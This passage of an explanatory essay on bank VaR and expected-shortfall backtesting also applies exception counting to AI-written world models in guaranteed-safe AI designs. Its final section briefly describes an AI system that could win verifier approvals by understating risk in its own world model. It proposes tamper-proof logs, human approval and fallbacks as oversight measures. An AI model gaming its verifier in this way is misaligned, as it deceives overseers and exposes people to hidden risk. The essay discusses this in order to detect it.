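over the five groups and rejects the model if the total is above 9.49, a threshold that an accurate model should exceed about 5% of the time. Suppose two banks each have six days with losses above the 97.5% VaR. One has 2, 1, 2 and 1 in the four tail groups, and its statistic is 0.65. The other has 0, 0, 1 and 5, with nearly all its losses at the extreme end, and its statistic is 10.9. A count of exceptions at 97.5% would treat the two banks as identical and find nothing unusual about either.

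Expected counts as small as 1.56 make Pearson's approximation unreliable, and the problem gets worse as the number of levels grows. Nass's version adjusts for this. A third version, the likelihood ratio test, fits a normal curve to the tail groups and checks whether its mean differs from 0 or its standard deviation from 1. As the number of levels increases, the likelihood ratio test approaches Berkowitz's test.

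Kratz and colleagues simulated 10,000 records for each case in the next table, which gives the percentage of records that each test rejects. The bank's model assumes a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation. The true distribution has fatter tails except in the normal rows, so those rows show false alarms and the others show power.

| True distribution | True expected shortfall above the model's | Days | Count of 99% exceptions | Nass, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 8 levels |
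|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 250 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Normal | 0% | 1,000 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 17% | 250 | 17.7 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 17% | 1,000 | 33.0 | 39.5 | 61.8 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 24% | 250 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 24% | 1,000 | 22.3 | 54.1 | 87.7 |
| Skewed t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 250 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 46.5 |
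| Skewed t, 3 degrees of freedom | 43% | 1,000 | 66.2 | 82.3 | 95.3 |

The 99% exception count is poorly suited to capital based on expected shortfall, as the two Student's t distributions show. The distribution with three degrees of freedom requires more capital than the one with five, but the count detects the faulty model less often, because the 99th percentiles of the two distributions are almost equal and the extra losses lie further into the tail.

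With one year of data, the Nass test is slightly worse than the simple count. The likelihood ratio test with eight levels is clearly better than the count, but it has a somewhat higher false-alarm rate and still misses nearly two-thirds of the models in the case with three degrees of freedom. With four years of data, both tests beat the count in every case. The improvement is mainly in detecting a wrong tail shape. In simulations with changing volatility, all three versions detected a wrong tail better than a wrong model of how volatility moves.

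### Counting the worst secured positions

Moldenhauer and Pitera wanted a test of expected shortfall as easy to explain as the exception count. They add each day's forecast expected shortfall to that day's profit or loss, and call the result the secured position. It is negative if the loss was larger than the forecast. The supervisor sorts the 250 secured positions from worst to best, adds them up in that order, and counts how many can be added with the total still negative.

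Suppose a bank's forecast is always $23.4 million, and its largest losses in a year are 40, 30, 25, 22, 21, 20, 18, 17, 16, 15, 15, 14, 14 and 13 million dollars. The secured position for each day is the forecast minus the loss, so the worst four are −16.6, −6.6, −1.6 and 1.4. The running total, starting from the worst day, is −5.8 after eight days and 1.6 after nine, so the count is eight. An accurate model should give six or seven. If the worst loss had been $80 million instead of $40 million, the count would be 13, but the number of exceptions to the 99% VaR would still be three.

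The proposed green zone runs from 0 to 11, the yellow zone from 12 to 24, and the red zone starts at 25. In 50,000 simulated years with normally distributed results, accurate forecasts stayed in the green zone 92.9% of the time and practically never reached the red zone. When results followed a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, accurate forecasts stayed in the green zone 89.4% of the time and reached the red zone in about 0.3% of years.

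The paper calls this remarkably stable, which is fair for the green boundary. The red zone is more of a problem, because 0.3% is about one year in 300, while an accurate model has ten or more exceptions in about one year in 4,000. The sum mixes calm and turbulent periods, so the paper also suggests dividing each day's secured position by that day's forecast if the portfolio's risk changes a lot.

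They applied the test to 125 samples of returns from American share portfolios between 2005 and 2015, and its zones mostly agreed with those from the exception count. They present this agreement as a way to switch tests smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that switching is worthwhile, because the new test mostly catches the same models. The results were also very similar to those from Acerbi and Szekely's Test 2, which needs forecasts of both VaR and expected shortfall.

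### Looking at the evidence every day

All of these tests, except the bank's running count, assume that the supervisor checks the statistic once, after a fixed number of days. A supervisor who checks it every day and acts the first time it crosses the threshold will flag accurate models far more often than the stated error rate, because each check is another chance for an accurate model to cross the threshold by luck.

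Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2026) developed e-backtesting to solve this problem. It works like a bet against the bank's forecast at odds that are fair if the forecast is right. For each day the supervisor calculates

e = max(L − VaR, 0) / ((1 − α) × (ES − VaR))

where α is the confidence level. If VaR is right and expected shortfall is not understated, e averages at most 1. The supervisor starts with an evidence value M of 1 and updates it every day:

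M today = M yesterday × (1 − λ + λ × e)

where λ is the share of M that the supervisor stakes that day. For the normal portfolio at the 97.5% level, VaR is $19.6 million and expected shortfall is $23.4 million, so the denominator of e is 0.025 × 3.8, or 0.095. Suppose M was 1.20 yesterday, λ is 0.01 and the bank loses $25 million today. Then e is 5.4 / 0.095, or 56.8, and M becomes 1.20 × (0.99 + 0.568), or 1.87. On a day without a loss above VaR, e is zero and M falls to 1.19.

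If the forecasts are right, the supervisor can't expect to gain from these bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the supervisor checks and however long the test runs. The supervisor can change the stake λ from day to day, as long as each choice uses only earlier data. One rule is to use the stake that would have made M grow fastest so far.

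The bank can't hide an understated expected shortfall by misreporting VaR. Whatever VaR it reports, the average of the VaR penalty described earlier is never below the true expected shortfall. If the reported expected shortfall is too low, the average of e is therefore above 1, and the reported VaR only affects how far above. A bank with a correct expected shortfall and a wrong VaR also has an average above 1, so the test can raise a false alarm.

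A threshold of 20 is very cautious. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) simulated accurate forecasts of 99% expected shortfall with normally distributed results, and M reached 20 within 1,000 days in only 0.16% of runs. The paper recommends lower thresholds, such as 3.5 for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In the simulations, the rate at 3.5 was 3.7% for normally distributed results and 3.1% for results from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The guarantee does not hold at these lower thresholds, so their error rates rest on simulations of particular distributions over 1,000 days.

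The next table gives the number of trading days the test needs to detect an understatement 80% of the time at a threshold of 3.5. The bank's VaR and expected shortfall are both too low by the percentage shown.

| Understated by | 95% level, normal | 99% level, normal | 95% level, Student's t | 99% level, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| 30% | 92 | 147 | 175 | 465 |
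| 20% | 197 | 384 | 491 | 1,371 |
| 10% | 974 | 1,708 | 2,446 | over 6,000 |

The supervisor can detect gross errors within weeks, without waiting for the end of the year. A 10% understatement, which saves the example bank $22 million of capital, takes four to seven years to detect if results are normally distributed, and more than 24 years at the 99% level if they have fat tails. The Basel level of 97.5% lies between the two levels in the table.

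The test takes even longer to detect a problem if the bank reports VaR correctly and understates only the losses beyond it. For the normal portfolio, the 99% VaR is $23.3 million and the 99% expected shortfall is $26.7 million. If the bank halves the gap between them, it reports an expected shortfall of $25 million, about 6% too low, and the test needs 3,670 days to detect the error. It takes this long because only two or three days a year have a loss above the 99% VaR, and e is zero on all the others.

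A long clean record can also slow the test, because it keeps the stake small after the model has gone wrong. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a bank that assumes constant volatility while the true volatility slowly rises and falls. M reached 3.5 within 1,000 days in 36% of runs when stakes were based on the whole history, and in 65% when they were based on the last 50 days.

### Why Basel still counts VaR exceptions

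Capital is now based on expected shortfall, but the zones and the multiplier still depend on exceptions to the 99% VaR. According to Kratz and colleagues, the 2016 standard also requires banks to consider more advanced tests. It lists tests of VaR at several levels, tests of VaR and expected shortfall together, and tests of the forecast probabilities, none of which sets the multiplier.

Timing is probably part of the reason. The Basel Committee proposed the switch to expected shortfall in 2012, a year after Gneiting's result. Acerbi and Szekely published their answer in 2014, and joint scoring followed only in 2016, by which time the Committee had settled the standard.

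Counting exceptions is also simpler, and its false-alarm rate does not depend on the shape of the distribution, unlike the chance of a false red result in Moldenhauer and Pitera's test. With 250 days of data, several of the alternative tests catch few inaccurate models that the count misses. For normally distributed results, the 99% VaR and the 97.5% expected shortfall are almost equal, so a model that gets one wrong usually gets the other wrong too.

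Even a perfect one-day test of expected shortfall would leave the stress calibration and the long holding periods in the capital figure unchecked.

Counting exceptions without measuring their size is a problem when the normal approximation fails. Suppose a bank's model leaves out the $200 million loss that its portfolio suffers on one day in 200, and the loss occurs. In Acerbi and Szekely's test, that day alone adds 8.5 to a sum that should average 6.25 over the whole year, enough to push an otherwise typical year over the 0.7 threshold. In the e-backtest with a stake of 1%, the loss multiplies M by about 20. The Basel count goes up by one, so a bank that had two exceptions before that day stays in the green zone and its multiplier doesn't change.

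## What the record of exceptions shows

Large banks rarely report the steady two or three exceptions a year that an accurate 99% model implies. Most have reported almost none in calm years, and some have reported more than ten within a few months during a crisis.

### Before 2007

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first study of the models that banks actually used. It compared six large American banks' daily results with their 99% VaR forecasts, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. To keep the banks anonymous, Berkowitz and O'Brien expressed all amounts in standard deviations of each bank's own daily results. The table also shows how a simple statistical model, explained below, performed on the same days.

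| Bank | Days | Exceptions | August to October 1998 only | Average VaR | Exceptions, simple model | Average VaR, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 3 | 3 | 1.87 | 6 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 581 | 6 | 5 | 1.74 | 6 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 585 | 3 | 3 | 4.41 | 13 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 573 | 0 | 0 | 5.22 | 4 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 746 | 1 | 1 | 5.62 | 12 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 586 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | 2 | 2.40 |
| Total | 3,640 | 16 | 14 | | 43 | |

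Accurate models would have produced about 36 exceptions. The banks had 16, and 14 of them fell in the three months when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The exception rate was 3.6% in those months and 0.06% in the rest of the period.

The losses were also large. Bank 6 lost 16 standard deviations in one day, although its VaR averaged 1.72 standard deviations. It would have stayed in the Basel green zone, with three exceptions in more than two years. Only bank 2, with five exceptions in three months, would have reached the amber zone.

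The simple model belongs to a family known as GARCH, which forecasts tomorrow's volatility from today's volatility and today's surprise:

variance tomorrow = ω + θ × (today's surprise)² + φ × variance today

Suppose a portfolio has a daily standard deviation of $10 million, so its variance is 100. Let ω be 5, θ be 0.10 and φ be 0.85. If the portfolio loses $40 million today, tomorrow's variance is 5 + 160 + 85, or 250. The standard deviation rises to $15.8 million, and the 99% VaR rises from $23.3 million to $36.8 million. After a day with no surprise, VaR falls to $34.3 million. The model uses only the bank's past daily results, not information about its positions.

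Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the GARCH model came close to the intended 1% of exceptions with an average VaR about half the banks' own, although a bank's own model should do better because the bank knows what it holds. The worst losses beyond the GARCH VaR were no larger than those beyond the banks' VaR. In the autumn of 1998, the GARCH VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%.

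The formal tests rejected the GARCH model about as often as the banks' models, so they don't show that it was clearly better. It had 13 exceptions at bank 3, where an accurate model would average six. The researchers fitted its initial parameters to the first 165 days, so its forecasts for those days had the benefit of hindsight. It also can't measure how much risk a new position adds, so no bank could use it to manage its trading book.

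In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, compared with the 74 that a 99% VaR implies. They estimated that the banks overstated VaR by between 19% and 79%.

### Why a bank would overstate its risk

These figures fit poorly with the view that banks understate their VaR to save capital. Under the 1996 rules, a bank that overstates its VaR by 79% needs capital of 3 × 1.79, or about 5.4 times its true ten-day VaR. A bank that reports its VaR accurately would need only 4 times, even if it were in the red zone every year. If banks care only about their capital requirement, fear of a higher multiplier can't explain overstatement on that scale.

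Part of the explanation, according to Berkowitz and O'Brien, is that some banks calculated VaR separately for interest rates, currencies and other categories and then added the figures, which ignores diversification. American rules required a simple sum across major risk categories. If two categories each have a VaR of $20 million and their results are independent and normal, the combined VaR is $28.3 million. Adding them gives $40 million, which is 41% too high. With three such categories, the excess is 73%. Both percentages lie within the Canadian range. Perignon and colleagues also name underestimated diversification as a cause, along with extreme caution.

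Fee income also helps explain the low number of exceptions, because the American banks included it in their daily results, where it hid exceptions. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that a large fraction of American and international banks tested their models against results that included fees and intraday revenue. Their simulations and bank data showed that this could lead to the acceptance of faulty models and significantly reduce required capital. A record without exceptions therefore doesn't always mean that a bank was cautious. Rules that took effect in 2013 required banks to remove this income from the backtest, so later counts are a stricter test than earlier ones.

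In *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, Manganelli (2001), an economist at the European Central Bank, cited supervisors' asymmetric penalties as another cause of over-reporting. Too many exceptions bring questions, extra capital and possibly the loss of permission to use the model, while too few bring no penalty. This fits Ewerhart's explanation of why prudent banks over-report.

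### The financial crisis

The Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions from 1998 until the summer of 2007. In the third quarter of 2007 it announced 16 at the 99% level, according to the *Risk.net* article *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. Credit Suisse reported seven at the same level. An accurate model averages 0.6 exceptions a quarter, and ten in a year put a bank in the red zone.

The same article gives counts for three American investment banks, but these used a 95% VaR, for which an accurate model produces about three exceptions a quarter. Lehman Brothers reported three, the expected number. Goldman Sachs reported five, which an accurate model reaches in about one quarter in five. Only the ten at Bear Stearns were clearly abnormal, since an accurate model reaches that count in about one quarter in a thousand. Lehman failed a year later, so the counts didn't rank the banks by danger.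 *Exceptions to the rule*, also in *Risk.net*, concluded that exceptions cannot be used to predict bank failures or distress.

A daily test of market losses was never meant to predict bank failure, which can also come from lenders withdrawing their money. At UBS, though, the problem lay in the trading positions, and the backtest entered the red zone only as the losses came in, after nine years of a clean record. The bank's own report on its losses said its investment bank had depended on VaR for risk management and that this proved "inappropriate", according to *Risk.net*'s *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) describes its investigation into whether, and why, UBS had recognised the extent of its subprime mortgage exposure only in August 2007.

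*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, a Federal Reserve study by O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), examined five large American banks from the early 2000s on. Before June 2007, which the study treats as the start of the crisis, the banks had almost no exceptions, and their VaRs were roughly twice the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days.

During the crisis, three of the banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, or seven to ten a year. The other two had them on 5% and 10% of days, or 12 and 25 a year. Average VaR at the first three was 40% to 70% of the loss exceeded on 1% of days, and at the other two it was at most 30%.

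Over the whole period, the share of exceptions did not differ significantly from 1% at four of the five banks, because years with too few exceptions offset years with too many. Tests for clustering of exceptions rejected every bank's model, but the Basel count does not test for it. A supervisor who had waited for ten years of data to gain statistical power would have passed most of these models.

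The banks' VaRs were slow to adjust. Most changes in the size of daily results happened within a quarter, while most changes in VaR took longer. Three of the five banks used historical simulation, and the five used about three years of price history on average.

A model of this kind is slow to catch up when volatility rises. Suppose a bank's VaR is the loss exceeded on 1% of the last 750 days, and the daily standard deviation of its results doubles overnight from $10 million to $20 million. The true 99% VaR is now $46.5 million. After 60 days, the volatile days make up only 8% of the window, and the model's VaR has risen from $23.3 million to about $27 million. At that point, losses exceed it on about 9% of days. The bank should expect about six exceptions over the 60 days.

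The choice of method doesn't fully explain the difference between the banks. Two of the three better banks used standard historical simulation, and so did one of the two worst. But the two worst banks barely changed their VaRs as the losses continued, and their forecasts were not significantly related to the size of the next day's result.

O'Brien and Szerszen also ran GARCH models on the banks' past results. These had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' own models, though still too many, and the exceptions did not cluster. But the GARCH models overreacted to large one-day losses, and at the three better banks, the bank's own VaR generally predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss better. The researchers' estimates of expected shortfall, the measure now used to set capital, were reasonable before the crisis but too low during it.

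The crisis record was worse in some places than in others. In *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a Simon Fraser University research paper, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions at Canada's five biggest banks over 4,340 trading days of the crisis period. This was close to the 43 expected, but results were inconsistent from bank to bank. Canadian banks had produced two exceptions in a longer sample before the crisis, so VaR that was far too high in calm markets was about right, on average, during the crisis.

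### Under-reporting when capital is short

Models that react slowly understate risk in a crisis even if nobody intends it. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied whether banks also understate risk deliberately, using data on 15 large global banks from 2002 to 2012. The banks averaged 0.62 exceptions a quarter, almost the same as the 0.63 expected from accurate models over 63 trading days. But the exceptions were unevenly spread, and the study concluded that banks under-report risk when their equity capital falls.

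A bank that loses capital may also take more or less risk, and an outsider who sees only its VaR can't tell whether a change comes from its positions or its reporting. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) explains that the number of exceptions distinguishes the two, because a change in risk doesn't affect how often losses exceed an accurately reported VaR. Suppose a bank doubles all its positions, so its true VaR rises from $23.3 million to $46.5 million. If it reports $46.5 million, losses still exceed VaR on 1% of days. If it reports $37.2 million, which is 20% too low, losses exceed the reported figure on about 3.1% of days, and the expected number of exceptions rises from 2.5 a year to almost eight.

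The reasoning works as long as a higher frequency of exceptions reflects a choice by the bank, but models that adjust slowly to market conditions could also explain it. Market turmoil reduces a bank's equity and produces exceptions at the same time. Comparing banks in the same quarter removes the part of a shock that hits all of them equally, but the banks hit hardest could still have both less equity and more exceptions even if no one changed the model. Exceptions can show that a reported VaR was too low, but they can't by themselves establish that the bank intended it.

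The reported VaR is least reliable when the bank has the least capital to absorb the error, whether the cause is deliberate understatement or a model that adjusts slowly. For a supervisor, this timing may matter more than the cause.

### From the pandemic to 2026

In the first quarter of 2020, as markets fell at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American banks recorded 207 exceptions, according to the *Risk.net* article *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. More than 300 banks with accurate models would be needed to produce that many in a quarter, and far fewer American banks have to run the backtest. Bank of America had seven, as *Bank of America, BNY Mellon incur VAR breaches* reported. The multiplier for seven exceptions is 3.65, which would have raised the bank's charge by 22%.

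Regulators largely disregarded the 207 exceptions because of the emergency, *Risk.net* reported. American rules allow this, since a bank must use the multiplier that matches its exception count unless the Federal Reserve notifies it in writing that something else is appropriate. In June 2020, the European Union passed a law that let supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that were not caused by deficiencies in a bank's model.

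Smaller bursts of exceptions followed. American banks had 14 in the last quarter of 2021, eight of them at JP Morgan, according to *Top US banks record 14 VAR breaches*. The next large burst came in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April. American banks recorded 34 exceptions that quarter, the most since the start of the pandemic.

European banks had exceptions in the same weeks. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two that month, and Deutsche Bank's 250-day count reached four, one short of the amber zone. *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone*, a *Risk.net* item, reports that Barclays had five exceptions during 2025 and stayed in the amber zone.

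This time the multiplier did rise for at least one big American bank. *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches*, in the trade publication Global Trading, reported that JP Morgan's went to 3.5 after the second quarter. The article presents the change as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve, while sources familiar with the bank called it automatic. The bank's exception count supports the sources' account. JP Morgan had two exceptions in each of three successive quarters, starting with the two described in Global Trading's *JP Morgan, BofA, Morgan Stanley lost $473m on six trading days in Q4*, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *VaR-based measure* (2014) sets a multiplier of 3.50 for six exceptions.

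The size of the losses did not affect this, as a comparison with Goldman Sachs shows. The loss figures below come from Global Trading's reading of the banks' Federal Reserve filings, including its article *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*.

| Bank | Period | Days | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2 | $231 million |
| JP Morgan | First quarter of 2025 | 2 | $203 million |
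| JP Morgan | Second quarter of 2025 | 2 | $188 million |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2024 | 2 | $687 million |
| Goldman Sachs | Second quarter of 2025 | 2 | $295 million |

JP Morgan's multiplier rose after it lost a total of $622 million on six days, while Goldman's stayed at 3 after it lost $982 million on four. Goldman already had to hold more capital for market risk because its VaR was higher, averaging $158 million in the third quarter of 2024 against JP Morgan's $69 million. But Goldman's two August losses averaged more than twice that VaR, and its multiplier would have been the same if they had exceeded VaR by only a dollar.

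JP Morgan's six exceptions are also weaker evidence against its model than they appear. An accurate model produces six or more exceptions in 4.1% of years. Six American banks dominate this business, and if all six had accurate models with independent results, at least one would have six or more exceptions in about 22% of years.

Goldman had three exceptions in the first quarter of 2026, the most of any large American bank, and its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in more than a decade, according to *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches*. A multiplier above 3 requires at least five exceptions in 250 days, so Goldman's must have been at least 3.40. Its two exceptions from the spring of 2025 would bring the total to five if they were still in the window. They were about a year old by then, so a few weeks' difference in timing could have kept the bank in the green zone. A later *Risk.net*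 article, *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*, reported that exceptions at American banks had more than doubled in a volatile third quarter.

### Should supervisors excuse exceptions in a crisis?

The treatment of the 207 exceptions in 2020 can be defended because they were close to being one event. In March 2020, markets around the world moved by more than they had in recent price history, and a model fitted to that history could not have forecast the moves. When many banks have exceptions on the same days, a supervisor learns much less about any one model than the binomial table would imply, because the table assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. The Basel Committee foresaw this in 1996 and allowed an exemption for a major shift in market conditions.

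If supervisors leave out crises, they have little evidence for testing a model. Of Berkowitz and O'Brien's 16 exceptions, 14 came from three months. Without those months, the six banks together had two exceptions in 3,255 days, too few for a supervisor to tell a good model from a bad one, though the supervisor might have noticed that all the VaRs were too high. A bank that expects relief in the next crisis also has less reason to pay for a model that reacts quickly. And if Begley and colleagues are right, relief suspends the penalty when a bank short of capital has most to gain from understating its risk.

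The claim that nearly every model missed the shock also needs checking bank by bank. In the crisis that began in 2007, one bank in O'Brien and Szerszen's sample had exceptions on 2.7% of days and another on 10%. The two banks faced the same markets but held different positions. A blanket exemption would have treated them alike and discarded useful information from the test.

The European condition is better in principle because it excuses an exception only if the model was not deficient. But supervisors have to decide whether a three-year price history that takes months to reflect a change is a deficiency or an accepted method. The rules let banks use such histories, so supervisors could hardly call all of them deficient.

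O'Brien and Szerszen suggest comparing the bank's VaR with one from a GARCH model. A bank or supervisor could calculate what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each past day, then fit the GARCH model to the results. If the bank's VaR has seven exceptions in a terrible quarter and the GARCH VaR also has seven, the market is the likelier cause. If the GARCH VaR has two, the bank's model has a problem that the crisis exposed but did not cause. The supervisor could then excuse the exceptions that both models share and count the rest. This would sometimes be unfair to the bank, since the GARCH model may do well partly by luck.

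### Penalties in a falling market

The other argument for relief is that the capital rule can make a market downturn worse. If prices fall and become more volatile, VaR rises and so does required capital. Exceptions then raise the multiplier as well. A bank that can't quickly raise new capital has to sell positions, which pushes prices down further and causes exceptions at other banks. Economists call a rule procyclical if it amplifies booms and busts.

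The multiplier can account for a large part of the increase. The portfolio with a daily standard deviation of $10 million has a requirement of $221 million under the 1996 formula. If volatility doubles and the bank's VaR follows at once, the requirement rises to $441 million with a multiplier of 3, or to $589 million if the bank is also in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4. To get back to $221 million, the bank would have to sell half its portfolio in the first case and about 62% in the second.

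The real rise is slower, because banks' VaRs react late and the formula averages them over 60 days. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaRs of different banks did rise together in the crisis, as the theory of a feedback loop predicts. But the rise took months, and they doubted that such a slow adjustment could set off strong feedback in the markets. They also cite Adrian and Shin, who found that the VaR of large financial institutions follows market volatility strongly but with a lag, and who regard the result as procyclical. In 1998, banks' VaRs showed even less sign of moving together. The six banks' VaRs were negatively correlated as often as positively, even between August and October. Correlations between their daily results were low, though they roughly doubled over five-day periods.

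A slow VaR model both delays the rise in capital and causes the exceptions. The bank that reaches a VaR of about $27 million after 60 volatile days, when the true figure is $46.5 million, has by then had about six exceptions and has a multiplier of 3.50. Ignoring the averaging, its requirement is about $301 million. A bank with the same portfolio and an accurate, fast-moving model has a requirement of $441 million with no penalty. In this example, the slow model leaves its bank with about a third less capital even after the penalty, and removing the penalty would widen the gap.

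Once the turmoil ends and volatility returns to its old level, the same penalty is too large. The right requirement is again $221 million, but the volatile days in the bank's price history still inflate its VaR, and the six exceptions count until they are 250 days old. The requirement stays near $301 million, 36% too high, for most of a year in which a regulator would like banks to lend and trade normally.

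That timing suggests a narrower form of relief than disregarding exceptions altogether. A supervisor could apply the multiplier while volatility is high and let it lapse early if the bank has updated its model and the exceptions have stopped. The drawback is more discretion, since the supervisor would have to decide which banks had improved enough while they were all asking for lower capital requirements.

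In April 2025, European bank sources told *Risk.net* (*Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks' VAR models*) that it was too early to say whether regulators needed to intervene to prevent unwarranted increases. JP Morgan's penalty a few months later followed the ordinary table. Regulators largely ignored the 207 exceptions, while the 34 counted for at least one big bank, and there is no published threshold for how bad a quarter has to be before the test stops applying.

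## Applying the same check to world models written by AI

A supervisor can count a bank's exceptions without understanding the model behind the forecasts. The same check could help wherever people have to rely on predictions from a model somebody else built, and one proposal for making AI systems safe depends on such predictions.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems that could do serious harm should have to give quantitative evidence of their safety, with standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In their view, testing is not enough, because testers can miss faults and conditions in use may differ from those in the test. Their proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects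 are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces either a proof that it does or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

Suppose an AI system decides each hour how much current an overhead power line carries. More current heats the line, and a hot line sags towards whatever is below it. The safety specification allows at most a 1% chance in any hour that the line gets hotter than 80°C. The world model predicts a probability distribution for the line's temperature from the weather and the planned current. The verifier approves a plan only if the predicted probability of exceeding 80°C is at most 1%.

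If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 4°C, its 99th percentile is 9.3°C above the central forecast, so the verifier approves any plan with a central forecast up to 70.7°C. If the true standard deviation is 5°C, a plan at that level takes the line above 80°C in about 3.1% of hours. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but the true risk is about three times the limit because the guarantee depends on the world model, which understates the standard deviation.

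### Why an AI system might write the model

Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the environment, as they have for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. One alternative they suggest is to have large language models write the world model as a program. AI systems would then do most of the work, and people could still read the result. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

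*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how this could work while a system is running. When an agent meets unfamiliar conditions, a language model writes a program that describes them, and a verifier checks the program and returns counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent acts on it and collects new observations, and the cycle repeats. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

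The arrangement resembles the internal models approach. A bank supplies its own risk model because it knows its positions better than the supervisor does, and an AI system would supply the world model because it can write and update one faster than people can. In both cases, the forecast limits the party that produces it. If the power line's AI system is rewarded for carrying more current, it will get more approvals with a model that understates temperatures. Even without any intent to deceive, developers who keep whichever models let the system complete the most tasks will tend to keep the optimistic ones.

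Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty. They also argue that if AI systems could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That shows at most that such a system contains good predictions, not that people can have them in a program they can inspect. Their stronger reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Explicit forecasts can also be scored against outcomes.

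### What carries over from banks

| Part of the check | At a bank | For an AI-written world model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast lodged before the outcome | The bank records Tuesday's VaR at Monday's close | The system sends each forecast to a log that it cannot edit |
| Outcome recorded by someone else | Staff outside the risk unit produce the daily result | Sensors or records that the AI system does not control |
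| Many comparable cases | 250 trading days | Hundreds of forecasts of the same quantity in similar conditions |
| Graded consequence | The capital multiplier rises with the count | Wider safety margins or narrower permissions |
| Fallback | The standardised approach | A fixed cautious rule or a human operator |

For the power line, the outcome is a thermometer reading, and the grid company can own the thermometer. Other outcomes require human judgment. If an AI system forecasts that its medical advice will harm fewer than 1% of patients, someone has to decide which patients it harmed, and that person's errors can affect the test result.

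A general-purpose AI system might forecast the effects of actions as different as a software update and a purchase, so comparable cases are hard to find. Suppose 225 of its 250 forecasts concern routine actions and never fail, while the other 25 concern risky ones and fail 10% of the time. The expected total is 2.5 exceptions, the same as for an accurate 99% model. The operator has to score the risky forecasts separately to find the fault, but 25 cases are too few to show it reliably.

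Under the Basel multipliers, a bank that understates its risk can still hold less capital on average than one that reports it accurately, and a check for world models that copied the multipliers would have the same flaw.

### Scoring a power line for 250 hours

The AI-written model gives a 99% upper limit for the line's temperature every hour. If the limit at three in the morning is 48°C, a reading of 49°C is an exception, even though the line is in no danger. Testing the model therefore doesn't require an accident, and collecting 250 results takes ten and a half days, compared with a year for a bank.

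Suppose the line has seven exceptions in that time, which would put a bank in the amber zone. Seven exceptions in 250 give an estimated coverage of 97.2%. By the calculation behind the Basel add-ons, the gap between the central forecast and the limit should be 22% wider, or 11.3°C instead of 9.3°C. That is close to the 11.6°C that a true standard deviation of 5°C requires. The verifier would then approve only plans with a central forecast of 68.7°C or lower. The line would have to carry about 2% less current, assuming that the air is at 25°C and that heating is proportional to the square of the current.

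The operator could restrict permissions instead. In the amber zone, a human might have to approve any plan above 90% of the line's usual maximum. In the red zone, the AI system could lose control of the line, which would go back to a fixed seasonal limit based on cautious weather assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and keeping a trustworthy backup that can take over safely. An exception count would be one way to define such a sign.

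Hourly results are less independent than daily trading results, though. If the wind drops unexpectedly for an afternoon, the line may be too hot for several hours in a row. Suppose the model is accurate overall, with exceptions in 1% of hours, but the exceptions come in runs that last three hours on average. The chance of five or more exceptions in 250 hours is then about 21%, compared with 10.8% if exceptions were independent, and the chance of ten or more is about 5%, compared with 0.025%. An operator who applied the Basel zones unchanged would wrongly take many good models out of service.

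The ten and a half days may also fall in mild weather. A model can be accurate between 20°C and 50°C but wrong near 80°C, where the safety specification matters, and a record from October is poor evidence about a July heatwave.

### Worst-case bounds

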